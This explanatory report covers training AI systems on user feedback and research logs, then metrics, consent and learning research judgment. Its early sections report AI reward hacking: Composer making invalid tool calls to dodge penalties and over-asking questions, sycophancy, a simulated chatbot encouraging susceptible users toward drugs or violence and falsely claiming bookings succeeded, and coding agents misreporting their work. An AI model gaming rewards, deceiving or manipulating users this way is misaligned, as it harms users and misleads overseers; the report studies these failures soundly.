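In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported A/B tests in which Cursor's five-hour training rounds improved its coding agent, Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues also described two ways Composer had exploited its reward.

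Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. The agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, which make up 70% of all tasks, and on 20% of hard ones. An honest attempt at a hard task then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0 because the example is dropped from the data.

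Honest attempts at hard tasks have a negative average reward, so a policy gradient update makes them less likely. Broken calls produce no update, so they gain some of the probability that honest attempts lose. Once the agent breaks every call on hard tasks, the average reward in the remaining data rises from 0.38 to 0.80, but the share of tasks it completes falls from 69% to 63%.

This exploit came from a rule about which data to keep. In the earlier examples of selection bias, outcomes were missing because of what a system showed or what people chose to rate. Here, whether an outcome stayed in the data depended on the model's output, so training could teach the model to keep its failures out of the data. Dropping every example with a certain kind of output has much the same effect as giving that output a reward of zero. Cursor deliberately gives Tab a reward of zero for showing no suggestion,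 but the equivalent treatment of Composer's broken calls was unintended.

Reweighting could not have fixed the cleaned data, because that data contained no broken calls to reweight. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

The second exploit came from the reward itself, not from missing rows. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

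### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users have work to do and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better. That is correct, but it assumes that V_r and V_u are the same, which is in doubt.

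GPT-4o is a difficult case for the broader claim. Users tried the sycophantic version in an A/B test before its release, and their reactions helped persuade OpenAI to release it. The test averages did not reveal the problem, though users' feedback helped OpenAI recognise it within days of the full release. A system that updated itself automatically from those averages would have continued in the same direction.

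The claim is more convincing for code, where a broken program gives its user an immediate reason to complain. Someone who wanted reassurance and got flattery has no such reason, and neither does a customer who thanks an agent without knowing that it never did the work. Users can expose cheating when they notice the failure and dislike it in time for their reaction to be logged.

Even at Cursor, monitoring caught the excessive questions. Cursor found more reward hacking in Composer 2.5, this time on artificial coding tasks with automatic tests. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that monitoring tools found and diagnosed those problems. Simulated training can therefore also expose cheating, if someone checks more than the score.

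### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

A model trained on a proxy that is accurate for nearly everyone can still learn harmful behaviour towards a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before any of the three company cases became public. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest answers.

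In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by, for example, drugs or violence. Most of these users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged them to give in to the temptation. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encourage them to give in, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

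Such behaviour is hard to notice. Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% of users approve of good advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone good advice gets 79.0% approval overall, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%. Giving good advice to ordinary users and encouragement to susceptible ones gets 80.2%. Training can produce that 1.2-point gain, but on a chart of average approval it would look like a small, welcome improvement.

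Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

In another setting, a booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, a less obvious exploit that the filter missed and that still earned a high reward. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

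Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had written the susceptible ones to reward harm. In the therapy setting, the descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the result didn't rely on this wording. Deployed chatbots aren't given such descriptions of real users, but they do have some personal information, and OpenAI observed that memories of earlier chats sometimes made sycophancy worse.

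Ratings from real users now give some support to the idea that harmful conversations can please people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude by their risk of distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgments or leading them to act against their values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had higher thumbs-up rates than average.

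Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to fall mostly when users recognise this kind of harm. Users chose whether to rate, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so the study can't show that the risky answers caused the approval. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use. These findings don't show that a deployed model has learned to target susceptible users, as the model did in the 2024 simulations.

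### What the defences can catch

Adding other rewards limits how far a model can exploit any one of them. Meta's version with the lower heart weight didn't repeat farewells the way the other version did, though it still used "bye" almost three times as often as the original. One weakness was that Meta applied each reward to a different set of prompts, so an answer with an unnecessary goodbye could earn a high heart score without being scored for helpfulness.

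Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the same answer is also helpful enough. This is stricter than adding the scores, because no number of hearts could make up for an unhelpful answer, but it still depends on the helpfulness model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by using it to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts that invited risky responses. This did not much change how common such responses were. Even if a broad reward doesn't favor these answers as users do, it may not counteract users' preference for them.

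For some products, longer-term outcomes are a better measure than a thumbs-up. If a bug appears a week after a programmer accepted some code, a later measure will catch it. But return rates did not protect ChatGPT's users from the sycophantic version, since people reportedly came back to it more often. Han and colleagues caution that retention is much harder to predict from a model's responses than hearts are. Asking people later whether advice had turned out well might be a better delayed measure, though Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them.

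Release gates fail in a different way. OpenAI had offline tests, expert testers and an A/B test, but none of its formal measures covered the behaviour that went wrong. An A/B test can add to the problem, because choosing the most popular version also optimises for popularity. Suppose 20 versions of a model vary independently, and by the same amount, in usefulness and flattery, and popularity is the sum of the two. On average, the most popular version will be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in both, even if nobody trained on users' ratings.

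Gates and monitoring are most informative when they measure something that training did not reward. Cursor could detect Composer's excessive questions because it tracked how often the model edited code, and Meta could count farewells. Both measures are easy to collect, but someone has to think of them first. OpenAI's decision to give more weight to hands-on testing therefore seems sensible, since its testers had sensed a problem that the company had no metric for. Monitoring also has to look at separate groups of users, because an average would hide the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found.

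A metric can become less useful for monitoring a model once the model is trained to improve it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so a low score on a similar test is weaker evidence that the model isn't sycophantic than it would be for a model without that training. A model could learn to avoid the phrases that the grader recognises as flattery and still agree with users too readily. To detect that, OpenAI would need a different test, such as giving the model each side's account of a quarrel separately and checking whether its verdict stays the same.

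## What the logs of AI research assistants contain

Researchers often find out whether an analysis was right only months after the session in which an assistant helped with it. The logs of research assistants therefore contain many early reactions and very few results. Most of the public evidence comes from Asta, which people use to search for and summarise papers, and from coding assistants, which scientists also use to analyse data.

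### What people asked Asta

The public log of Ai2's Asta has 258,935 queries and 432,059 interactions, such as clicks, from February to August 2025. It covers only users who chose to share their de-identified data for research, according to Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026).

Asta had two interfaces. PaperFinder returned a ranked list of papers, each with a short summary of why it was relevant. ScholarQA wrote a report with citations, in sections that the reader opened one at a time. Queries averaged 17 words on PaperFinder and 37 on ScholarQA, compared with about 5 on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's ordinary academic search engine.

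Haddad and colleagues used a language model to label 30,000 queries by purpose, allowing more than one label per query. Broad exploration of a topic was the most common purpose, at 65% of PaperFinder queries and 52% of ScholarQA queries. Users sought guidance on methods in about 9% of queries on each interface. On ScholarQA, they sought a draft of academic text in 6% of queries, gaps in the literature in 5%, and help interpreting data in only 1%. The log therefore contains far more literature searches than decisions about what to study or how to interpret a result.

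The median session lasted four minutes on PaperFinder and eight on ScholarQA, where a report took about two minutes to arrive. Haddad and colleagues counted a session as over after 45 minutes without activity. But half of ScholarQA's users and 42% of PaperFinder's went back to an earlier report, typically four to six hours later. An operator who recorded the final outcome at the end of the session would miss this later use.

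ScholarQA didn't accept follow-up questions, so its logs lack the corrections that make chat logs informative. Some people typed corrections into the feedback box instead, including one who asked Asta to add "a historical component". The released files also leave out the thumbs ratings and the text of the reports. They list each report's section titles and cited papers, so outsiders can see only part of what users were reacting to.

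### Whether a click means success

Haddad and colleagues count a query as successful if the user clicked through to the page of at least one paper. Thumbs ratings were too rare to use for this, since users rated fewer than 2% of reports but clicked on at least 15% of PaperFinder's reports. They also report that clicks better predicted whether someone would return to Asta, but this advantage is less clear, because first-time visitors who gave a thumbs-up were likely to come back, and for later visits the paper describes clicks only as "at least as good" an indicator.

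A bigger problem is that readers who find the answer in the report have no need to click. On PaperFinder, clicks fell by 24% between a user's first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues think that experienced users were getting enough from the list itself. Counting clicks as success would make PaperFinder appear to get worse for the people who kept using it. On ScholarQA, by contrast, users became 27% more likely to open the evidence behind a citation.

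Clicks carry some information about quality. Users clicked on 5.5% of the ScholarQA reports that a language model graded as good and 3.8% of those it graded as poor. If half of all reports are good, a click raises the chance that a report is good from 50% to 59%, but the absence of a click lowers it only to 49.6%. About 95% of reports got no click, so the log provides almost no information about the quality of most reports.

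Users returned after 62.3% of the good reports and 54.7% of the poor ones. On the same assumption, a return raises the chance that the report was good to 53%, and a failure to return lowers it to 45%. Either outcome is weak evidence about a single report, but averages over thousands of reports could still separate a good system from a poor one.

Training on clicks could also reward the wrong kind of report, because readers have more reason to click when a summary hints at a paper's finding than when it states it. Clicks also vary with the type of request. PaperFinder queries that asked for written content had about half the usual odds of a click. Haddad and colleagues take this as a sign of lower satisfaction, which is plausible for a tool built to find papers. But someone who wants a paragraph also has less reason to open a paper, and click data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

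### Coding sessions and verified success

A coding assistant's log contains more of the work itself, including code, commands, results and the user's replies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Most sessions were ordinary programming, but the share spent analysing data or writing documents rose from about 10% to 20%. Scientists were among the largest occupational groups outside computing.

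Anthropic had Claude read each transcript and decide whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. It counted a session as a *verified success* only if Claude judged it a success and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation.

People with at least intermediate expertise in the task reached verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions and at least partial success in 91% to 92%. Novices did so in 15% and 77% of sessions, respectively. The second measure includes partial successes, and many sessions leave no hard evidence, so the large gap between the measures doesn't mean that most successes were false.

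Research probably leaves less evidence of success than programming does. A correct data analysis may end in a chart, with no test to pass and no code worth saving. Consistent with this, verified success among people in software jobs was 34% in sessions that changed code and 30% overall. Managers had the highest rate in sessions that changed code, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to say when they have what they wanted.

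A user's explicit confirmation that a task succeeded is weaker evidence than a passing test. In Kongsilp's simulations, customers thanked agents that had not done the work. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone later used the code.

### The failures that developers noticed

Public logs let outsiders study failures in more detail. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. Some were chat histories that developers had exported and published. The rest were recorded with the developers' permission and came from an early version of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026).

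Tang and colleagues looked for *misalignment*, meaning cases where an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended and the developer then objected. A language model extracted possible episodes from each whole session, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model rejected 46% of them. In many of the rejected cases, the flagged behaviour hadn't bothered the developer. This left 16,118 episodes, and two experts who reviewed a sample of 200 found 93% genuine.

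In 38% of episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. In 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a feature worked when the developer's next message showed that it didn't. (An episode could belong to more than one category.)

These are shares of the failures developers complained about, which can differ greatly from the shares of all failures. Suppose an agent breaks 100 instructions and makes 100 false claims, and developers object to 80 of the broken instructions but only 20 of the false claims. Broken instructions will then appear four times as common as false claims in the log. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about small bugs, which developers often fix by hand without comment.

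The logs also seldom show whether anyone resolved a problem. Tang and colleagues could not tell in 91% of episodes. Someone training a model on such logs would often have the complaint but not know whether the agent's next attempt was any better.

### When a model decides what counts as success

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a Claude judge counts a Claude Code session by Anthropic staff as successful if the agent clearly succeeded at the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure isn't comparable with the verified success rates of about 30%, because the users are different and the judge doesn't require hard evidence of success.

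A lack of corrections can mean that the work was right or that nobody noticed what was wrong. Suppose an agent gets 70% of analyses right, and users catch and correct half of the wrong ones. In the logs, 85% of sessions will have no corrections. If users come to trust the agent and catch only one wrong analysis in five, the figure will rise to 94%, even though the agent has not improved.

Less checking by staff is unlikely to explain the whole increase in Anthropic's success rate. If the agent's true rate had stayed at 26%, staff would have had to miss about two thirds of its failures by May. Some successes also leave good evidence in the transcript. In one open-ended case, Claude traced crashing training jobs to a debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Transcripts rarely contain such a clear check on how a dataset was interpreted.

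The label can also undercount success, because open-ended research often changes direction after a result and a judge may misclassify a new request as a correction. A judge that is shown how the work turned out has more evidence, as in Anthropic's test of whether models could suggest better next steps than researchers.

Comparing the language-model judge with human readers can still leave errors unnoticed. On SWE-chat, a language model scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or higher out of 100 for success, and human annotators did the same for 88 of a sample of 100 sessions. This agreement is reassuring about how the model reads transcripts, but the annotators also judged from the sessions, so both could miss an error that left no trace there.

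Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into several of these problems in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026). The study used a language model to judge 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. The model tended to count a session as successful when the user quit without complaining. It assessed each transcript separately, so it missed cases where a user later undid the work or retried a failed task in a new session.

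METR also warns that some messages logged as the user's may not come from a person. When someone has Claude Code start further agent sessions, its messages to those agents can look the same as typed ones. The log could then record a message such as "looks good, now run the next experiment" as human approval, even though it was one model's assessment of another's work.

Deng checked 100 supposedly human messages from METR's most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. The true error rate for this user's messages could still be up to about 3%, and other people may automate more. Agents delegated at least one task to another agent in 48% of SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, so a log should record the author of each message when it is written.

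### From a click to a replication

Outcomes that give better evidence of whether the work was right usually take longer to arrive. The table lists seven outcomes roughly by delay and ranks them by the strength of that evidence. The ranking is a judgment, and particular cases will differ.

| Outcome | Usual delay | Closeness to the truth (1 = closest) | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
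| Click on a paper | Seconds to minutes | 7 | Readers who got the answer from the summary |
| Passing test | Seconds to minutes | 3 | Anything the test doesn't check |
| Accepted edit | Minutes to days | 5 | Errors that the user didn't notice |
| Return to the tool | Hours to weeks | 6 | People who return out of habit |
| Finished analysis | Hours to months | 4 | Mistakes in the data or method |
| Replication | Months to years | 1 | Results that nobody tries to repeat |
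| Later use by others | Years | 2 | Wrong results that became popular |

A passing test ranks above a finished analysis because the test checks something specific, while a researcher can finish an analysis without checking it. The test is worth much less if the assistant wrote it to fit its own code. Later use by others ranks below replication because people sometimes build on results that turn out to be false.

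SWE-chat shows why an accepted edit is weak evidence of good code. When agents wrote nearly all of the code that developers saved, 65.0% of the agents' lines survived, compared with 55.9% when developers and agents shared the writing. But the mostly agent-written code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for the shared code. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny. If so, training a model on surviving code would give more weight to developers who checked the code less carefully.

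Rerunning a published paper's code and data to check its results has become much faster. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on CORE-Bench, which tests this task, in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. An operator could therefore have a model rerun finished analyses and log whether the numbers match. This would catch a result that the code doesn't produce, but not a biased sample or a badly chosen method. Repeating the study with new data still takes as long as collecting the data.

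Later papers can also serve as outcomes. Asta now has a tool that proposes theories and predictions from published papers. Ai2's *Frequently asked questions* reports that only about half of the predictions could be checked against later papers. Most of those held, though riskier predictions held far less often. Training only on the predictions that could be checked would favour questions that other researchers were already studying.

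### Whose work is missing

Whether a session can be used for training depends on the user's account and settings. These were the main terms on the providers' own pages in 2026, from Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* and Ai2's answers:

| Service | Does the provider train on users' sessions? |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Yes, while the user's training setting is on |
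| Claude Team, Enterprise and API | Not by default |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and API | Not by default |
| Asta | Only if the user opts in |

Anthropic used to train only on data from consumer users who had agreed to it, but now trains on their data unless they object (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that users could still opt out after a revision in July 2026. Opting out keeps stored chats out of future training runs, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, but doesn't remove them from models already trained. Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety systems flag, for example in safety research.

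These defaults leave out much professional research. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from the ChatGPT Edu accounts a university gives its staff unless the university opts in, but it trains on those from a student's personal account by default. Asta's terms require people with regulated data, such as patient records, to run their own copy, where Ai2 can't see the datasets. Clinical research is therefore likely to be underrepresented in the logs.

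Limits on consent can also leave a logged outcome without its context. When users answer Claude Code's prompt to rate a session, Anthropic stores the rating without the transcript. Users can agree to share the transcript afterwards, but Anthropic says it can't use that copy for training. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for training on the full environment the agent worked in, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A log might therefore include a user's complaint about an analysis without the files needed to understand it.

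SWE-chat can also miss sessions where the developer gave up on the agent's work entirely, because it receives a session only if the developer saves some code. The current version has almost 18,000 sessions, with an average success score of 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 10% of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2.

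A provider's own log can include abandoned sessions, which aren't a random sample. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 19% of novices' sessions that ran into trouble failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A log without abandoned sessions would therefore miss more of the novices' failures. Asta's records of experienced users are also selective. They come mostly from people for whom the tool worked at the start, because only 10% of first-time users who met an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked.

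The logs also don't record work done away from the assistant. A researcher may drop an idea after talking to a colleague, or find in the lab that a suggested experiment fails. METR notes that people mostly give AI the tasks they expect it to do well, so a high success rate in transcripts is weak evidence of how well it would do the tasks they keep for themselves.

Even if a decisive result arrives, the session may have been deleted by then. Anthropic keeps consumer data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. The standard for business accounts is also 30 days. Ai2 deletes datasets uploaded to Asta after seven days. A replication two years later could therefore be matched to the original session only for some users, unless the researchers had kept their own copy. Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default, and a research group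 can extend that period.

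## Whether logged research decisions can teach research judgment

The log of a research project records decisions as well as outcomes, such as which explanation to test first or when to give up on an idea. Researchers often call skill at these decisions *taste*. If a log shows what a researcher knew, what they did next and how it turned out, a model could perhaps learn from it which decisions to make. That argument rests on five premises:

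1. The log contains the evidence that the researcher had at the time.
2. The result depended on the decision, and not mainly on how well someone carried it out.
3. We can assess the options that the researcher didn't try.
4. Good results reflect good judgment more than luck.
5. Lessons from one laboratory hold in another.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic has used session logs to compare models' judgment with that of its own researchers. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. Nine Claude models read the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or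 the researcher's choice was better.

Over 129 such moments, Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so the judge doesn't simply prefer suggestions from models. Anthropic doesn't break this figure down by model.

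Anthropic acknowledges that the 64% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement. Suppose a researcher and an equally skilled colleague each independently pick a good next step 70% of the time. In the moments where the researcher picked badly, the colleague will do better 70% of the time. So a model with no better judgment than the researcher could still have a win rate of 64% on detours.

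The two sets of moments also allow a rough estimate of how a model would do overall. If a share p of all moments are detours, and Mythos Preview wins 20% of the others, its overall win rate is

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p),

which reaches 50% when p is about 68%. If half the moments were detours, it would win 42% of the time, and if one in ten were, 24%. On the same assumption, Opus 4.5 would break even only if 97% of moments were detours. Experienced researchers presumably go astray at far fewer than two in three decisions, so at these rates they would usually do better to trust their own choice.

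The comparison between models is more informative, since they were all tested on the same moments. But this was an evaluation, and Anthropic doesn't report training a model on the logs. If a company used the judge's verdicts as a reward, it would matter much more whether the five premises hold.

### What the researcher knew

Logs omit many of the reasons for a decision. Air Street Press' *AI needs science’s search history*, an August 2026 essay in an investment firm's publication, points out that biologists do much of their reasoning in hallways, at benches and on whiteboards, while the results arrive weeks later somewhere else. If asked to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards, they will probably give a tidied version.

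Records of computer-based work have gaps too. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchTrails, a dataset built from Git repositories, which store the changes made to a project's code. The dataset includes researchers' code but not their notebook output or the contents of their log files. It can therefore show that a researcher replaced a formula after four days, but usually not the numbers that prompted the change.

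The obvious response is to record more as the work happens. Alasdair Russell's genome-editing group at Cambridge has begun to log its discussions as a graph of ideas. The graph branches when a meeting produces two plausible experiments, and a branch becomes inactive when someone stops pursuing it.

A short record may also be enough for some purposes. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, every model proposed five small experiments, once as a single agent and once as a team. It then forecast whether each result would pass a threshold it had set in advance. A fresh copy of the same model made its own forecasts from only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments, without the first copy's reasoning or literature search.

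Kanke compared the forecasts by their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, where lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, and the fresh copies scored 0.006 worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Always forecasting the average pass rate on the other papers scored 0.240. The short descriptions seem to have held most of the information that was useful for forecasting. However, each description had to be complete enough for a different agent to run the experiment, and few ordinary session logs are that complete.

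### What caused the result

An experiment can fail because the idea was wrong, but also because a reagent had degraded or the sample was too small. A model that learns only that the experiment failed may draw the wrong lesson. Published negative results often leave the cause unclear. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals, which found that only 30% of the studies discussed whether they were large enough to detect an effect.

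An example from Kanke's experiments shows how a pass or fail can mislead. Four agents tested the same hypothesis, that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three models that reviewed the results read all four as support for it. But three agents had set the pass threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A model trained on a log of passes and fails would learn that the same idea was right three times and wrong once.

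Whether an idea gets a sound test also depends on who carries it out. Two models coded all of Kanke's experiments, and the auditors judged 18% of one model's experiments and 3% of the other's unsound.

One remedy is to have the same person or model carry out every idea, so that differences in the results mostly come from the ideas. Another is to record what each experiment showed, not just whether it met its threshold. In Kanke's study, half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. If the aim is to learn, running those experiments was a reasonable decision.

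Assigning credit over a whole project is much harder. The typical project in ResearchTrails has 15 recorded decisions, and every project led to a paper at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. There are no failed projects for comparison, so we can't tell from publication which decisions helped. The dataset does label what became of each decision. Researchers kept 76% of them, replaced 12% and abandoned the rest. But a decision can stay in the code because it worked or because nobody questioned it.

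### Five experiments considered, one run

If a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, it learns the outcome of only that one. This is the selective labels problem. Air Street Press argues that a model trained on such a record can learn to imitate the laboratory's taste in experiments, but nobody can tell from the record whether that taste was good. Reweighting the outcomes to correct for the selection won't help much unless the laboratory also recorded each experiment's propensity, meaning its probability of being chosen.

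Anthropic had a model assess the untried suggestions. The model had access to the session's outcome, which depended on the researcher's choices. It could identify a suggestion that resembled what eventually worked, but the transcript would contain much less evidence for a good idea that nobody tried.

Air Street Press proposes a fuller record. Before the outcome is known, researchers would write down:

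- the evidence they have
- every option they considered, including those they dismissed in a sentence
- the expected result, confidence and cost for each option
- the option they chose, and why.

Afterwards, researchers would add what happened and how it changed their minds. The essay also warns that people may start writing to look good once someone scores their decisions.

A written record still gives no outcomes for the rejected options, so the essay suggests that laboratories sometimes try their second choice. A funder could reserve a small part of a grant for this, on condition that the laboratory deposits both the record and the result. This is a form of exploration, limited to options that already look plausible. It would work better with some randomness, because a laboratory that decides when to try its second choice may do so mainly when it already doubts its first.

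Suppose a laboratory makes 200 decisions, each among five options, and runs its second choice instead of its first in a random tenth of them. That gives about 20 outcomes for second choices. If 40% of those succeed, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the laboratory could detect only a large difference between its first and second choices. Several laboratories would have to pool their results to detect a smaller one. Even then, the other three options in each decision would have no outcomes.

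In fields where experiments are cheap, researchers can run every experiment they propose. Kanke had a separate agent attempt all 415 proposed experiments, including those the proposing agents had ranked last. A set of five experiments cost about $15 on average when a single agent proposed it and $24 when a team did, including the cost of generating the ideas.

With the lower-ranked experiments included, the agents' first choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. Auditors valued the first choice most in 38% of sets, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that an agent happened to write first did nearly as well as its first choice, which had an advantage of only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

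Agents tended to list obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the order they had listed them. Results for only the first choices would not have shown how little the ranking added. However, the auditors were models, and they judged each experiment's value after seeing its result. Human experts might have valued different experiments.

### Judgment and luck

A good research decision can lead to a bad outcome even when the experiment is well run. Suppose half of all decisions are good and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half are poor and succeed 40% of the time. If a model trains only on the successes, 40% of its training examples will be poor decisions. We would need about 48 outcomes each from a researcher who always decides well and one who always decides poorly for the expected difference in their success rates to reach two standard errors. Collecting that many takes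 days for small computing experiments but could take a career when each experiment lasts months.

Hindsight makes this worse, because a sensible choice can look like a detour in the log. An engineer who first checks the most likely cause of a crash has chosen sensibly, even if the cause turns out to be something else.

Averaging over many decisions reduces the effect of luck but requires many comparable cases. An alternative is to judge decisions before anyone knows the outcome. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

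Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Among confident judgments made after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Each researcher was compared only with researchers from the other pair, so the rise wasn't just due to discussion partners persuading each other. Some early disagreements came from misreading a proposal, while others were real differences over whether a technique would work.

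The final benchmark contains 92 comparisons where the judgments were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on these is 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the top score among many models is probably due in part to luck.

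Strength on other tasks doesn't seem to carry over to this one. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks but scored near chance. Part of the difficulty may come from the format, because when two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

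The 53% figure may be the more worrying one for training on logs, because a log usually records one person's choice without the discussion and filtering that raised agreement to 77%. If other experts would often have chosen differently, a model trained to predict the logged choice may mostly learn that person's habits.

Experts can also agree and still be wrong. Kanke cites a study in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

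### Training on research records

Several groups have built datasets to teach models how research unfolds, but of the four described here, only ResearchTrails records decisions made by human researchers. Gong and colleagues started from about 15,000 NeurIPS papers published between 2022 and 2025 and kept projects whose repositories showed at least a month of work before publication. A language model grouped the code changes into research decisions, each of which had to be backed by a citation to an exact piece of code. The dataset contains 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, about 4% of the original papers.

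They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict the next decision in a project from the first one, two or three. A second model, the judge, scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by whether it acted on the same part of the project and made the same kind of change as the actual decision. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.20 after Qwen3-8B trained on the recorded decisions, and to 1.51 after reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. Scores from a different judge, not used in training, rose by a similar amount, so the gain didn't come only from exploiting the first judge's quirks.

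The predictions are still fairly loose. Gong and colleagues tested the judge on steps that were deliberately related to the real one but different, and these scored 2.39. A bigger concern is that the reward measures resemblance to what the researchers did next, so a model would get full marks for repeating a researcher's mistake and could get none for suggesting something better. Researchers later replaced or abandoned nearly a quarter of the decisions in the dataset, and the reward doesn't account for this.

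*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies a similar measure to whole research communities. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and the benchmark compares these with what the same communities published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. They chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approach. So models don't yet predict well what researchers will pursue, although a proposal can be good even if nobody pursued it.

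*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) tries to recover the missing steps by working backwards from finished papers and proposals. One model generated 1,170 plausible histories of the searching, reading and discarded ideas behind them. A second model hid the final idea from the first and checked each step for leaks, so that the early steps would not give the idea away. Guo acknowledges that the histories may still be neater than real research, with too few failures, and has not shown that training on them improves a research agent.

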